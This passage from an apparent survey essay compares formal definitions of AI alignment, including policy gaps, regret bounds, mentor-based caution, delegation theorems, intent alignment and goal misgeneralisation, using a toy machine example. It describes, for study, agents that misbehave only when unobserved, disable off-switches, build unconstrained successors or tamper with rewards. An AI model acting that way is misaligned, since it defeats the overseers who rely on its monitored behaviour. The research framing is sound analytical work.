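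Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first provably efficient learning methods for a repeated version of the assistance game. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, and the assistant sees only her action before it responds. They define *assistance regret* as the difference between the total reward earned and the total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. Their methods eventually earn at least a share $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best pair's average reward. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. If the best pair averages 0.9 per round, the guarantee is about 0.57, though this is a worst case and many problems may be easier. The rounds share no physical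 state, so the model cannot represent an action like the shortcut, which ruins every later round.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one.

### The user's knowledge as the standard

Another standard, *subjective regret*, also allows for ignorance about the environment. It compares the agent with an optimal agent that knows everything the user knows but not how the world really works. The standard therefore requires only knowledge that the user could in principle give the agent.

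The drawback is that the user's mistakes become part of the standard. Suppose the user believes that the shortcut breaks the machine only one time in ten. The user would then value taking it on every run at $2/0.19 \approx 10.5$, slightly more than careful runs. An agent that shares this belief takes the shortcut and breaks the machine at once. It has no subjective regret, but its policy gap is 8.

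A *regret bound* is a proven upper limit on regret. The usual proofs assume that one of the agent's initial hypotheses accurately describes the user's beliefs. If those beliefs are too complicated for the agent to model, the bound guarantees nothing. This is most worrying for an agent that is capable enough to do great damage but not to understand why the user would object. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives an example in which a robot's model of a person's preferences omits something she cares about and, with positive probability, the robot continues to take suboptimal actions indefinitely.

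One proposed repair adds a second requirement, that running the agent should not make things worse than a baseline, such as letting the user carry on alone. The comparison needs a moment, $S$, at which someone could take over from the agent and act as well as possible. The agent's *dangerousness* is

$$\mathbb{E}[U(\text{baseline until } S,\ \text{then optimal})] - \mathbb{E}[U(\text{agent until } S,\ \text{then optimal})],$$

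where $U$ is utility and the user's beliefs determine the probabilities. For the machine, let the baseline be quick runs, let $S$ be the end of the first run, and suppose the user's beliefs are correct. An agent that takes the shortcut then has a dangerousness of $9.9 - 2 = 7.9$. If we counted only the reward up to $S$, the shortcut would look better than the baseline, 2 against 0.9, because the harm comes later. An agent with no good model of the user can still keep its dangerousness at zero by copying the baseline. It may be of little use, which is why the proposal keeps the regret bound as well.

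Critics and defenders also disagree about how much safety follows from a regret bound when its assumptions hold. If disabling its own off-switch would cause the principal a greater loss than the bound allows, an agent that satisfies the bound won't do it, and the proof doesn't have to discuss off-switches. Critics find this suspiciously easy. They expect that a system able to invent new concepts will have to direct its own learning, and that it may develop its own aims in the process. Proving the bound would then require first solving the problem that the bound was supposed to solve. Defenders compare the method to cryptography, where a proof of security covers every attack within its assumptions without listing any of them.

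The inference is sound, since a policy gap of at most 1 rules out taking the shortcut immediately, whatever the agent's reasons. The critics doubt the premise, and nobody has yet proved such a bound for a highly capable system. The comparison with cryptography also has a weak point, because the proof covers only the actions in the model. An agent that can affect the world in ways the model omits, for example through a bug in the software that contains it, could satisfy the bound and still do harm.

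### Measuring against a mentor

If an agent can learn what a shortcut does only by taking it, it may break a machine before it learns that the shortcut is harmful. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, point out that an agent guaranteed to find the best policy in any environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that can't be undone. They therefore ask the agent to match the best of several mentors, who may be human operators or trusted AI policies.

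This need not limit the agent to the performance of any one mentor. Suppose one mentor always runs the machine carefully but idles in X, while another repairs it promptly but always runs it quickly. The highest value either mentor achieves is 10 in W and 7.1 in X. An agent that repairs like the second and then runs the machine like the first achieves the optimal values, 10 and 8. But if every mentor uses only quick runs, an agent can match them all and still have a gap of 1.

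Their agent weighs many hypotheses about its environment and normally takes the action with the highest expected reward. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible that some rewards are as low as −L, a large negative number. After a long run of good rewards it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose, hence the "golden handcuffs". If the chance of getting −L forever is $p$, the predicted value, as a discounted average per step, is at most

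$$1-(L+1)\,p.$$

When even the best plan has a predicted value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over for that step. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger this.

Mentors also take over at random, so that the agent can learn from them. At step $t$, a takeover starts with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and lasts $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, mentors are in control more than half the time around step 1,000, about 19% around step one million and 3% around step one billion.

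Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as the best mentor at almost every step. The number of exceptions in the first $T$ steps grows no faster than roughly $T^{2/3}$. But the constants in the theorem are enormous. The theorem bounds the sum of the squared shortfalls, and the bound includes the term $6(L+1)^2T^{2/3}$. Since no shortfall can exceed 1, the sum is already at most $T$. With $L = 999$, the theorem doesn't improve on this until $T$ is above $2\times10^{20}$. The agent may learn much faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

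The regret bound also can't protect the machine by itself. Like the policy gap, it is measured from the situation the agent has already reached, so an agent that has broken the machine does as well from then on as any mentor would.

A separate theorem covers safety. Let $E$ be an event that a computer program can recognise, such as "the agent takes the shortcut", and let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. There is a constant $C$ such that if

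$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

the agent never brings about $E$ on its own initiative until a mentor has done so. The proof depends on how many hypotheses the agent takes seriously. Among them is a world that behaves exactly like the real one until $E$ happens and gives −L forever afterwards. Nothing the agent has seen can rule this world out if $E$ has never happened. The shorter the description of $E$, the more probable such a world is, and if L is large enough, the agent won't risk it.

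One shortcut by a mentor doesn't remove the protection completely. If $L$ is 1,000 times larger than the theorem requires, the shortcut must have happened at least 36 times before the agent could take it on its own initiative. But each extra bit in the description of $E$ doubles the required $L$. An event that takes 20 bits to describe needs an $L$ of about a million times $2^C$, which makes the regret bound useful only after far more steps. A catastrophe with a long description may not be covered.

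Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge other limits. Nobody can compute the agent's decisions exactly, so any real system would only approximate them. The agent avoids harmless novelties along with dangerous ones, including any achievement beyond its mentors' ability. The mentors must stay safe even in situations the agent led them into. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who took over later might be unable to stop it.

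### Measuring against the principal's own choices

A principal deciding whether to hand over the machine doesn't need to know the optimum. She needs to know whether the agent would do better than she would. The optimal value cancels out of that comparison:

$$V^{\text{agent}}(s)-V^{\text{principal}}(s) = \text{principal's gap} - \text{agent's gap}.$$

The agent that always chooses quick has a value of 9 in W. Suppose the principal means to be careful but sometimes takes the shortcut by mistake.

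| Principal's rate of shortcuts | Principal's value in W | Gain from delegating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −1 |
| 1% | 9.27 | −0.27 |
| 1.4% | about 9 | about 0 |
| 5% | 7.24 | 1.76 |
| 20% | 4.29 | 4.71 |

A principal who makes mistakes 1% of the time should do the task themselves, while one who makes mistakes 5% of the time should delegate it to the agent, even though the agent's policy gap is 1 in both cases.

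Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, analyse the choice of whether to delegate to an agent. In their model, the principal is unsure about both the state of the world and the agent. She *values* the agent if, for every decision problem and every option in it, she expects the agent's choice to be at least as good for her as that option, so she would be willing to delegate any decision to it.

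They start with an agent that shares her payoffs and differs only in its beliefs. For this case they cite a theorem by Dorst and colleagues (2021), that she values the agent if and only if she *totally trusts* it:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[X \mid \mathbb{E}(X) \ge t\big] \ge t \quad \text{for every quantity } X \text{ and number } t.$$

Here π stands for the principal's beliefs, not a policy, and the inner expectation is the agent's. If she learns that the agent expects $X$ to be at least $t$, she must come to expect that too. In their example, the world is in one of two states that she considers equally likely, and the agent gives the true state a probability of 0.8 or 0.9. Betting 1 on either state is worth 0 to her, but the agent always bets on the right one, so delegating is worth 1.

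The next theorem also allows the agent's values to differ from the principal's. The principal values the agent if and only if the agent strictly prefers act $a$ to act $b$ whenever she would strictly prefer $a$ to $b$ after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants. The theorem assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs and values, that it might break a tie either way, and that the available acts are varied enough for someone to combine parts of different ones.

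This last assumption explains why universal delegation is so demanding. Suppose one possible version of the agent picks $b$ where the principal would want $a$. Someone can then construct two acts whose results differ only if the agent is of this kind. The principal expects to lose by delegating that choice, so she doesn't value the agent. For the machine, a choice between a careful and a quick run is enough. The agent picks the quick run, and the principal loses 0.1 on it.

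The acts also include gambles, so agreeing on how to rank sure outcomes isn't enough. But the theorem gives less reason for alarm than "near-perfect alignment" suggests, because any loss counts as failure, whether it is a wrecked machine or one part in a million on a single contrived choice. If the principal would accept a small loss ε on every decision, many more agents would qualify.

Delegating particular decisions requires much less. Suppose the principal must decide whether to accept a bet that pays $1-x$ if it rains and costs $x$ if it doesn't. She gives rain a probability of 0.5, while the agent's estimate is 0.6 whenever it is going to rain and 0.4 whenever it isn't. At $x = 0.5$, the bet has an expected value of zero if she decides alone, but the agent accepts it only when it will rain, so delegating is worth 0.25 in expectation. At any other $x$, delegating is never worse than deciding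 for herself. She would still disagree with the agent about some bets. If she knew that its estimate was 0.6, she would be certain of rain and would accept at $x = 0.9$, where the agent declines. Delegating these bets is safe because the agent's excessive caution never loses her anything she could have won alone.

Similarly, an agent that always chooses quick in W but idles in X could run the machine while the principal handles repairs. A blocked machine is then worth 7.1, whereas it would be worth nothing if the principal left everything to the agent.

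A difference in values can still cancel out the benefit of better information. In another of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it. Opening it is worth 2 on average. If Bob chooses for her, he can first rule out one of the two numbers that aren't in the box. If he wanted what Alice wants, his choices would bring her an average of about 2.33. But Bob values every opened box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, each half the time. He therefore sometimes opens a box he should leave or leaves one he should open, and her average falls to about 1.92, slightly less than she would get by deciding for herself.

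An agent may also have options that the principal lacks, which Herrmann and colleagues call its *reach*. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and both open a box whenever its average payoff isn't negative. Alice can choose from three kinds of box and earns about 0.67 per box. Bob can also choose from two more kinds that contain only positive amounts, and he earns 1.9 per box. Alice would gain by delegating to Bob for any fee below about 1.23 per box. Greater reach can also do harm, because the additional options may include worse ones.

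The main drawback of using the principal as the standard is that the standard can be very low. A principal who takes the shortcut on 20% of runs should delegate to an agent that takes it on 10% if those are the only choices, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the agent is well aligned, since it still has a gap of 4.2.

She also has to know her own error rate. The decision changes at a rate of about 1.4%, which she can't measure on a single machine because the first mistake breaks it. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that principals could learn when to delegate by trying both options repeatedly, but they add that this method becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. Their model also treats each decision as a single choice, and they leave sequences of decisions to future work. The machine comparison avoids this limitation by treating the choice between two whole policies as one decision.

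### Conditions for tolerating the remaining risk

Even if an agent is better than the alternatives, the risk that remains may be unacceptable. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) make this argument about robots that keep learning after release. They think full alignment is impossible because people's values differ, change over time and are too complex to encode fully. Even a robot aligned as closely as possible may still do something intolerable. They compare the task to building a playground, where children will sometimes fall and the designer tries to keep the falls rare and minor.

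They accept misalignment only if the risk remaining after all reasonable precautions meets three conditions. It must be *limited*, which depends on how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are, whether the damage is reversible, and whether small harms could add up. It must be *justified* to the public, taking into account who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it, and who can get protection or compensation. And its assessment must be *modifiable* when circumstances change.

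Because the first condition considers reversibility, it can favour "always quick" over the agent that takes the shortcut once in a hundred runs, even though the shortcut agent has the smaller policy gap at γ = 0.9. The second condition includes people whom the principal's reward function may ignore. If a breakdown can injure a worker next to the machine, the principal's willingness to accept ε = 1 doesn't show that the worker has accepted it too.

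The conditions include no numerical thresholds. Van Lier and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act calls for providers of high-risk systems to judge the remaining risk acceptable but doesn't fully settle how they should decide. The researchers' own account also leaves much to judgement. Two careful assessors could disagree about whether a one-in-a-million chance of a breakdown is limited enough. Instead of a threshold, the researchers propose introducing robots in stages, with tests in public settings before anyone uses them at home and a chance to stop at each stage.

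Staging helps with changes that no earlier test could have revealed. If the machine's parts begin to wear and quick runs become risky, a principal who approved "always quick" based on the old figures should withdraw her approval. Withdrawing it is useful only while the machine still works, so a risk of irreversible damage also undermines the condition that the assessment be modifiable.

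## Achieving the intended goal and trying to achieve it

The comparisons so far measure an agent's results against those of the optimum, a mentor or the principal herself. An agent with a policy gap of zero is therefore exactly aligned whether it wants to help, wants something else or wants nothing at all. Other definitions of alignment depend on what the agent is trying to achieve, so they can classify the same agent differently.

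### Definitions based on aims

In Paul Christiano's influential definition, from *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), a system is aligned with a person, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano called this property *intent alignment*.

Intent alignment concerns an assistant's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An intent-aligned assistant can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or fail to realise that the person it is helping would mind the side effect. Learning more would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned. It may be meaningless to ask whether a system is aligned in this sense if it is too limited to recognise the person.

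Suppose an assistant believes that H likes apples and buys some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it is trying to do "what H wants" under that description, even though buying apples isn't what H wants. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading. Taken strictly, it excludes an agent that has the machine's reward table built in and would follow it whatever the principal said. That agent's policy gap is zero today, but it would carry on with careful runs if the principal came to prefer quick ones.

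A well-meaning agent also has to decide when to ask questions. Christiano expects it to weigh how much the choice matters, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be. The robot in an assistance game weighs similar considerations when deciding whether to gather information.

Christiano prefers the narrow definition because he thinks the problems it leaves out are less urgent and need different techniques. He also calls the definition extremely imprecise. A system's motives can't be inferred from the objective that shaped it. For example, evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but people don't generally aim at that. He finds "what H wants" even harder to define than "trying".

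Critics doubt that motive and competence separate cleanly. An agent that learns from demonstrations but has a wrong model of human mistakes may infer a completely wrong reward function and pursue it skilfully. Its behaviour so far could be that of a well-meaning agent with a false belief or of an agent pursuing something unrelated. Defenders of the distinction reply that an agent that is really trying to help would look for evidence that it had misunderstood, but this works only if the agent is competent enough to recognise such evidence.

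Leike and colleagues define a solution to the agent alignment problem as a policy that produces behaviour in accordance with the user's intentions. This definition falls between the two approaches because it uses the user's intentions as the standard but applies that standard to the agent's behaviour. They also distinguish the alignment of the policy from the alignment of the reward model that trained it, so a good reward model doesn't guarantee that the policy is aligned.

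Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give "trying" a more definite meaning. A policy plans towards *internally represented goals* if:

- it has internal representations of outcomes that its behaviour could influence;
- it has internal predictions about which plans would lead to which outcomes;
- it consistently uses both to choose actions that it predicts will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, which are its goals.

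A program with an explicit planner could meet these conditions, and so could a single neural network that plans implicitly. A two-line table with "careful in W, repair in X" meets none of them, although it is exactly aligned. How far existing policies plan in this way was an open question when Ngo and colleagues wrote their paper. They cite a policy for the game Capture the Flag with particular neurons that respond when an opponent takes the agent's flag. This supports the first condition but provides little evidence about the third.

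### Misalignment as a difference between utility functions

Aims can also enter a formal definition. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, compare two utility functions, $u_A$ for the agent and $u_H$ for the human who designed it. Each gives a score to an entire course of events. For the machine, that score is the discounted total of the rewards. Their measure is

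$$\text{misalignment} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,|u_H - u_A|\,\big],$$

where the expectation covers the histories that the agent's actual policy, $\pi$, produces in the true environment.

The human's utility $u_H$ depends on what really happens, while the agent's depends only on its actions and observations. Everitt and Hutter therefore first replace $u_H$ with its expected value given those actions and observations, so that the agent's goals don't count as misaligned for ignoring something the agent can't perceive.

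The two scores also need a common scale, since changing the units or adding a constant would alter the difference between them without altering any choice. Everitt and Hutter provide one by shifting and rescaling both functions so that each has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1. They don't specify which policies generate the histories for these averages. The agent's own policy would not work, because every agent would then have an expected utility of zero, however well or badly it acted.

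For example, suppose the averages weight three policies equally for an agent that starts in W. The agent's utility comes from the earlier proxy that gives a reward of 5 per step in B.

| Policy | Human's total | Normalised | Agent's total | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 10 | 0.843 | 10 | −0.679 |
| Always quick | 9 | 0.562 | 9 | −0.735 |
| Shortcut at once | 2 | −1.405 | 47 | 1.414 |

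The agent takes the shortcut, and its misalignment is 2.819, the distance between the last two normalised scores. This figure depends on the mix of policies.

Everitt and Hutter relate this measure to two others. The *true value* of an agent is the human's expected utility when the agent acts, and its *µ-intelligence* is the agent's own expected utility in the true environment, µ. They prove that

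$$\text{true value} \ge \text{µ-intelligence} - \text{misalignment}.$$

The proof takes one step, because the difference between two averages can't exceed the average absolute difference. For the agent that takes the shortcut, the two sides are equal, since $1.414 - 2.819 = -1.405$.

The two sides of the inequality can also be far apart. Suppose an agent has the same utility function but has never discovered the shortcut, so it runs the machine carefully. Its µ-intelligence is −0.679 and its misalignment is 1.522, so the inequality guarantees only that its true value is at least −2.201. Its true value is in fact 0.843, the best of the three. Everitt and Hutter thought most AI systems of 2018 were like this, with goals that would be poor if optimised to the extreme but too little ability for that to matter.

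They expect the true value of highly intelligent agents to fall rapidly as misalignment grows. That may be right, but the inequality doesn't show it. The inequality gives only a lower bound on the true value, so we can use it to prove that a capable, aligned agent is useful, but not that a capable, misaligned agent is harmful.

Everitt and Hutter later replaced the report with a paper first released in 2019 and now titled *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021). The paper separates the rewards the designer intended from those the agent receives, rather than building on a general measure of misalignment. It examines when an agent would gain by interfering with the process that produces its rewards.

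### Four agents

The definitions come apart most clearly on agents whose results and aims don't match.

A well-meaning but mistaken agent has the principal's own reward table but believes that the shortcut never breaks the machine. It takes the shortcut at once, with a policy gap of 8. It is trying to do what the principal wants, so it is intent-aligned. Its misalignment under Everitt and Hutter's definition is zero because its utility function is identical to the principal's, and the whole loss appears as low µ-intelligence. It fails the standard of Leike and colleagues, since wrecking the machine isn't behaviour the principal intended.

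**An agent with another goal.** On the machine without a shortcut, the earlier agent that gets 5 per step in B has a gap of zero in every state, but it isn't intent-aligned, because its goal is to be in B. Everitt and Hutter's measure doesn't detect the difference in goals, because no policy that starts in W can reach B, so the two utility functions agree on every history that can occur. Their definition compares aims, but only within one environment. Leike and colleagues' distinction fits this agent well, since its policy is aligned but its reward function isn't.

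The agent described earlier takes the shortcut only when the inspector's light is off, so it behaves well only while someone watches. If the light is off at one step in a hundred, at random, and the state records the light, the agent fails the every-state criterion for ε = 1. This is because its gap in W is only about 0.66 when the light is on but 8 when it is off.

If the modeller leaves the light out of the state, there is only one state W, and the agent appears to take the shortcut at random on 1% of its runs. The gap is then 0.73 and the agent passes. If the modeller has data only from inspections, the estimated gap is zero. The every-state criterion takes the worst case only over what the modeller includes in the state, and averages over or misses everything else.

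Leike and colleagues call this fault the *absent supervisor* problem, in which an agent has an incentive to cheat when nobody is supervising it. Ngo and colleagues worry about policies with enough information about their own situation to misbehave only where they predict that supervisors won't notice. Such an agent isn't trying to do what the principal wants. But a simple reflex triggered by the light would produce the same behaviour without any aim, so telling the two apart requires evidence about what happens inside the agent.

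An agent can be aligned by luck. Suppose someone fills in an agent's policy table by picking an action at random for each state. There are three actions in W and two in X, and no choice in B matters, so one table in six is exactly aligned. An agent that follows such a table isn't trying to do anything. To apply Everitt and Hutter's measure, we have to supply a utility function, and several would explain the table equally well. If we choose the principal's own, misalignment is zero. If we choose one that gives 1 for every careful run or repair and 0 for everything else, misalignment is about 0.57, with the same mix of policies as before.

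| Agent | Largest policy gap | Intent-aligned | Everitt and Hutter's misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning but mistaken | 8 | Yes | 0 |
| Wants B, but has no shortcut | 0 | No | 0 |
| Careful only when watched | 8 with the light in the state, 0.73 without it | No, if it has aims | Depends on its utility function |
| Right by luck | 0 | No | Depends on the utility function we supply |

Sometimes it is unclear which row an agent belongs in. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that has the right goals but never considers that something might change them, and so does nothing to protect them. We could call it incompetent, because it fails to secure what it wants, or misaligned, because its choices show indifference to what its goals become. They accept that both can be rational accounts of the same agent.

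### Whether a small gap is all that matters

Someone who cares only about results can argue as follows:

1. The intended objective covers everything the principal wants.
2. The policy gap is the whole expected loss by that objective.
3. The agent's policy gap is small in the environment where it will work.
4. The principal therefore has little to lose, whatever the agent is trying to do.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Every definition of the gap assumes the first premise. If the principal also cares about the agent's motives for their own sake, that premise applies only if the reward function includes those motives. The second premise is true by definition, as long as the principal is content to average over chance outcomes.

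The third premise is the main problem, because people measure gaps in the environments they know and then use the agent in others. A gap of zero in one environment doesn't indicate which changes to it would be harmful, but information about the agent's aims can. If we know that an agent wants to be in B, we can predict that it will become dangerous as soon as an engineer adds a shortcut.

An agent's aims also determine whether learning more shrinks or widens its gap. The well-meaning agent has a gap of 8 because it doesn't know what the shortcut does, and telling it the truth reduces the gap to zero. An agent that wants to be in B but has never discovered the shortcut has a gap of zero in W, and telling it the truth raises the gap to 8. Ngo and colleagues make this point about a policy that plans with learned models of the world and of reward. If the reward model is biased, a better world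 model can lead to worse outcomes, because the policy plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a map that assigns a policy to every change in the environment's probabilities. The agent is *robustly capable* if its policy is optimal after every such change. A measurement in one environment reveals only one entry in this map, so two agents can share that entry and differ in all the others.

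One of their examples is a system that answers questions about the weather. If the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", a robustly capable system whose answers are scored against the real weather will stop relying on the gauge. Suppose the developers also ask about sunshine, which they can't observe directly. One system might report its own best guess, and another whatever the developers would judge to be true. As long as the developers' judgements are correct, both systems get the same feedback.

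Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce the honest system, even if every judgement during training is correct. The theorem doesn't give the probability of getting a system that isn't honest, and because it concerns honesty, it doesn't directly bound a policy gap. But a principal who values true answers will lose value once the developers' judgements are wrong.

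### When the coin moved

Experiments have produced agents that remain skilful in a new environment while apparently pursuing the wrong goal, a failure called *goal misgeneralisation*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the game and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. Each level has a newly generated layout, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

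Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to get a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent learned to get there reliably. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. The reward function was correct throughout. In training, going right and getting the coin earned the same reward, and the agent seems to have learned the easier of the two.

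Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the basic result and found another remedy. When the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to collect it anywhere.

A success rate alone may not show whether an agent is trying to achieve the intended goal. Some coins lie on the way to the end of the level, so an agent that ignores coins will still collect many of them. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava better. To interpret the 59%, an evaluator has to know how often an agent that ignores coins would succeed.

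The agent had learned the wrong goal, but it took some work to identify which one, since it might have been heading for the wall or simply moving right. Its training method used two components, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates how valuable each situation is. The critic's estimates were highest near the end of the level and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, so what counts as the agent's goal depends on which component we examine.

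This is fair evidence that describing an agent in terms of aims can be useful. "It goes right" correctly describes what the agent did at a kind of wall it had never encountered, which we couldn't have learned from its scores on ordinary levels. But the description is a hypothesis about behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives might also explain what they saw. They didn't show that the agent plans in the sense Ngo and colleagues describe.

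The formal definition of goal misgeneralisation is meant to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. It compares two explanations of a system's path through the environment. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some reward function, and the other treats it as a device following a fixed rule without a goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and the agent explanation makes the observed paths more probable than the device explanation does.

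Langosco and colleagues tested the definition in a small gridworld. A system that reliably walked to the goal's old location counted as an agent with probability 0.9999, the same as one that always found the real goal. A system that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere counted as one with probability 0.07. The method needs a list of possible goals with a probability for each. They say the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

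### Extending the criterion to a family of environments

A defender of the policy gap can reply that CoinRun reveals a fault in the test, not in the criterion. The agent's gap was small when the coin was at the end of the level and large when it was elsewhere, so measuring the gap in both kinds of level would have revealed the problem without asking what goal the agent was pursuing. On this view, the criterion should cover every environment the agent might meet.

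*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) develops this idea by describing a family of environments as a set of *levels* and measuring the policy gap in each, averaged over that level's starting states.

A level is *distinguishing* if an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly can lose more than some amount $C$ under the intended objective. In a non-distinguishing level, such an agent loses nothing.

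Their first theorem extends the earlier warning about *average* gaps to training. Suppose one training machine in a hundred has the shortcut, all start in W, and the agent wants to be in B. Its average gap in training is 0.08, so training that stops once the average gap is below 0.1 can produce this agent. If every machine in use has the shortcut, the agent's average gap there is 8. The theorem proves that this can happen in general when distinguishing levels are rare enough, but not how likely it is.

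Their second theorem concerns the *largest* gap in any level. Because the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in all of them, so the smallest achievable worst-case gap is zero. Coming within ε of zero is the same as meeting the every-state criterion with the level included in the state, so the guarantee holds for any mixture of levels. If the agent can't see the level, the guarantee weakens by the smallest worst-case loss that any single policy could achieve.

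Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared training methods in three simulated mazes. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. Agents trained on a fixed mixture of levels learned to go to the corner unless about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. The alternative methods use an adversary, a program that searches for levels where the agent's gap seems large and trains the agent on those. In this maze, all of them produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of the original levels had it elsewhere.

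To estimate the gap, the adversary must estimate the best possible return. A practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. This estimate fails if the agent has never come close to the best behaviour, because its shortfall then looks small. In a maze where the agent earns rewards for opening chests but tends to hoard keys, the most flexible adversary did worse with this estimate than ordinary training. When a graph algorithm supplied the true best return, the same adversary prevented the failure in all three mazes, even when only one original level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Evaluators of real systems seldom have such an algorithm.

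The reply therefore succeeds only within the chosen family. If no machine in the family has a shortcut, a gap of zero across the family doesn't show what the agent would do with a shortcut. The two-question test of Brown and colleagues covers every transition rule at once, but only for a rational agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that training can include the distinguishing levels once someone finds them and that the reward is correct in those levels.

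An agent that behaves well only while watched is the hardest case for this approach, because testers can add an unobserved condition to the family only if the agent can't tell that they are testing it.

An agent's aims are useful as evidence about the gap in situations where nobody has measured it. A principal who could calculate the gap in every situation the agent will ever face wouldn't need to know its aims, but nobody can do that. Aims can't replace the gap, because the agent in the first example means well and still breaks the machine.

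### Language-model agents

The clearest experiments use small games, where a designer can move a coin and count the outcomes. Evidence for language models is less direct. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a test in which Gopher, an older DeepMind model, evaluated arithmetic expressions and could ask for the value of any unknown variable. When an expression contained no unknowns, the model still asked a question, apparently because it had learned to ask at least one question rather than to ask only when it lacked information. The mistake does little harm, and a habit would explain it just as well as a goal would.

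A more serious example concerns InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback. It gave competent answers to questions its developers hadn't meant it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. Ngo and colleagues report a conjecture that it may have learned to be informative, whereas its developers wanted it to be helpful within limits. The behaviour alone doesn't establish this.

The concern is greater for agents that carry out long tasks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of failures in such systems, warns that training on feedback may reward looking correct instead of completing the task. Over a long run, even a small difference between the intended and learned objectives can affect many later actions before anyone notices. The sum of one-step gaps describes the same effect.

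Developers can try to catch errors earlier with *process reward models*, which grade each intermediate step instead of only the final answer. According to the survey, the evidence for them comes mainly from mathematical reasoning, where a grader can check each step by itself. This evidence doesn't show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long run, whose individual steps could each look correct.

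## Whether a reward function can express what was intended

Every definition of the gap so far assumes a reward function $R$ that captures what the principal wants. We can answer some objections to this assumption by choosing a different $R$ or including more information in the state. Other objections involve goals that no $R$ can express, so we have to measure the gap in another way.

### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

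The machine's rewards, like its transitions, are *Markov*, meaning they don't depend on the agent's past. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks such rewards can express. One of its definitions treats a task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses the task if all the acceptable policies are optimal from the starting state and every other policy is worse.

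Their simplest counterexample has two states with two actions in each, and the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state. Suppose the agent runs the machine once every morning and once every afternoon, and the principal wants one careful run and one quick run a day, in either order. With Markov rewards, a policy's value is a part that depends only on its morning choice plus a part that depends only on its afternoon choice. Writing $c$ for careful and $q$ for quick, with the morning first,

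$$V(c,q) + V(q,c) = V(c,c) + V(q,q).$$

The two policies the principal wants therefore can't both be better than the two she doesn't want. If $(c,q)$ and $(q,c)$ are both optimal, so are $(c,c)$ and $(q,q)$.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies is the optimal set for some reward function if and only if we can list allowed actions for each state so that the set consists of every policy that keeps to the lists. A reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others then makes that set optimal. This result applies the zero-gap theorem in reverse. It also means that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

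A positive ε can express some tasks that exact optimality can't. For example, a principal might allow at most one quick run a day. Any reward function that makes all three acceptable policies optimal also makes two quick runs a day optimal. With the original rewards of 1 and 0.9, one quick run a day leaves a gap of at most 0.53 and two leave a gap of 1, so a tolerance of 0.6 separates them. Abel and colleagues prove this kind of result only for policies that don't randomise. An agent that randomises, choosing quick 55% of the time, has a gap of 0.55, which is within the tolerance, although about 30% of its days contain two quick runs.

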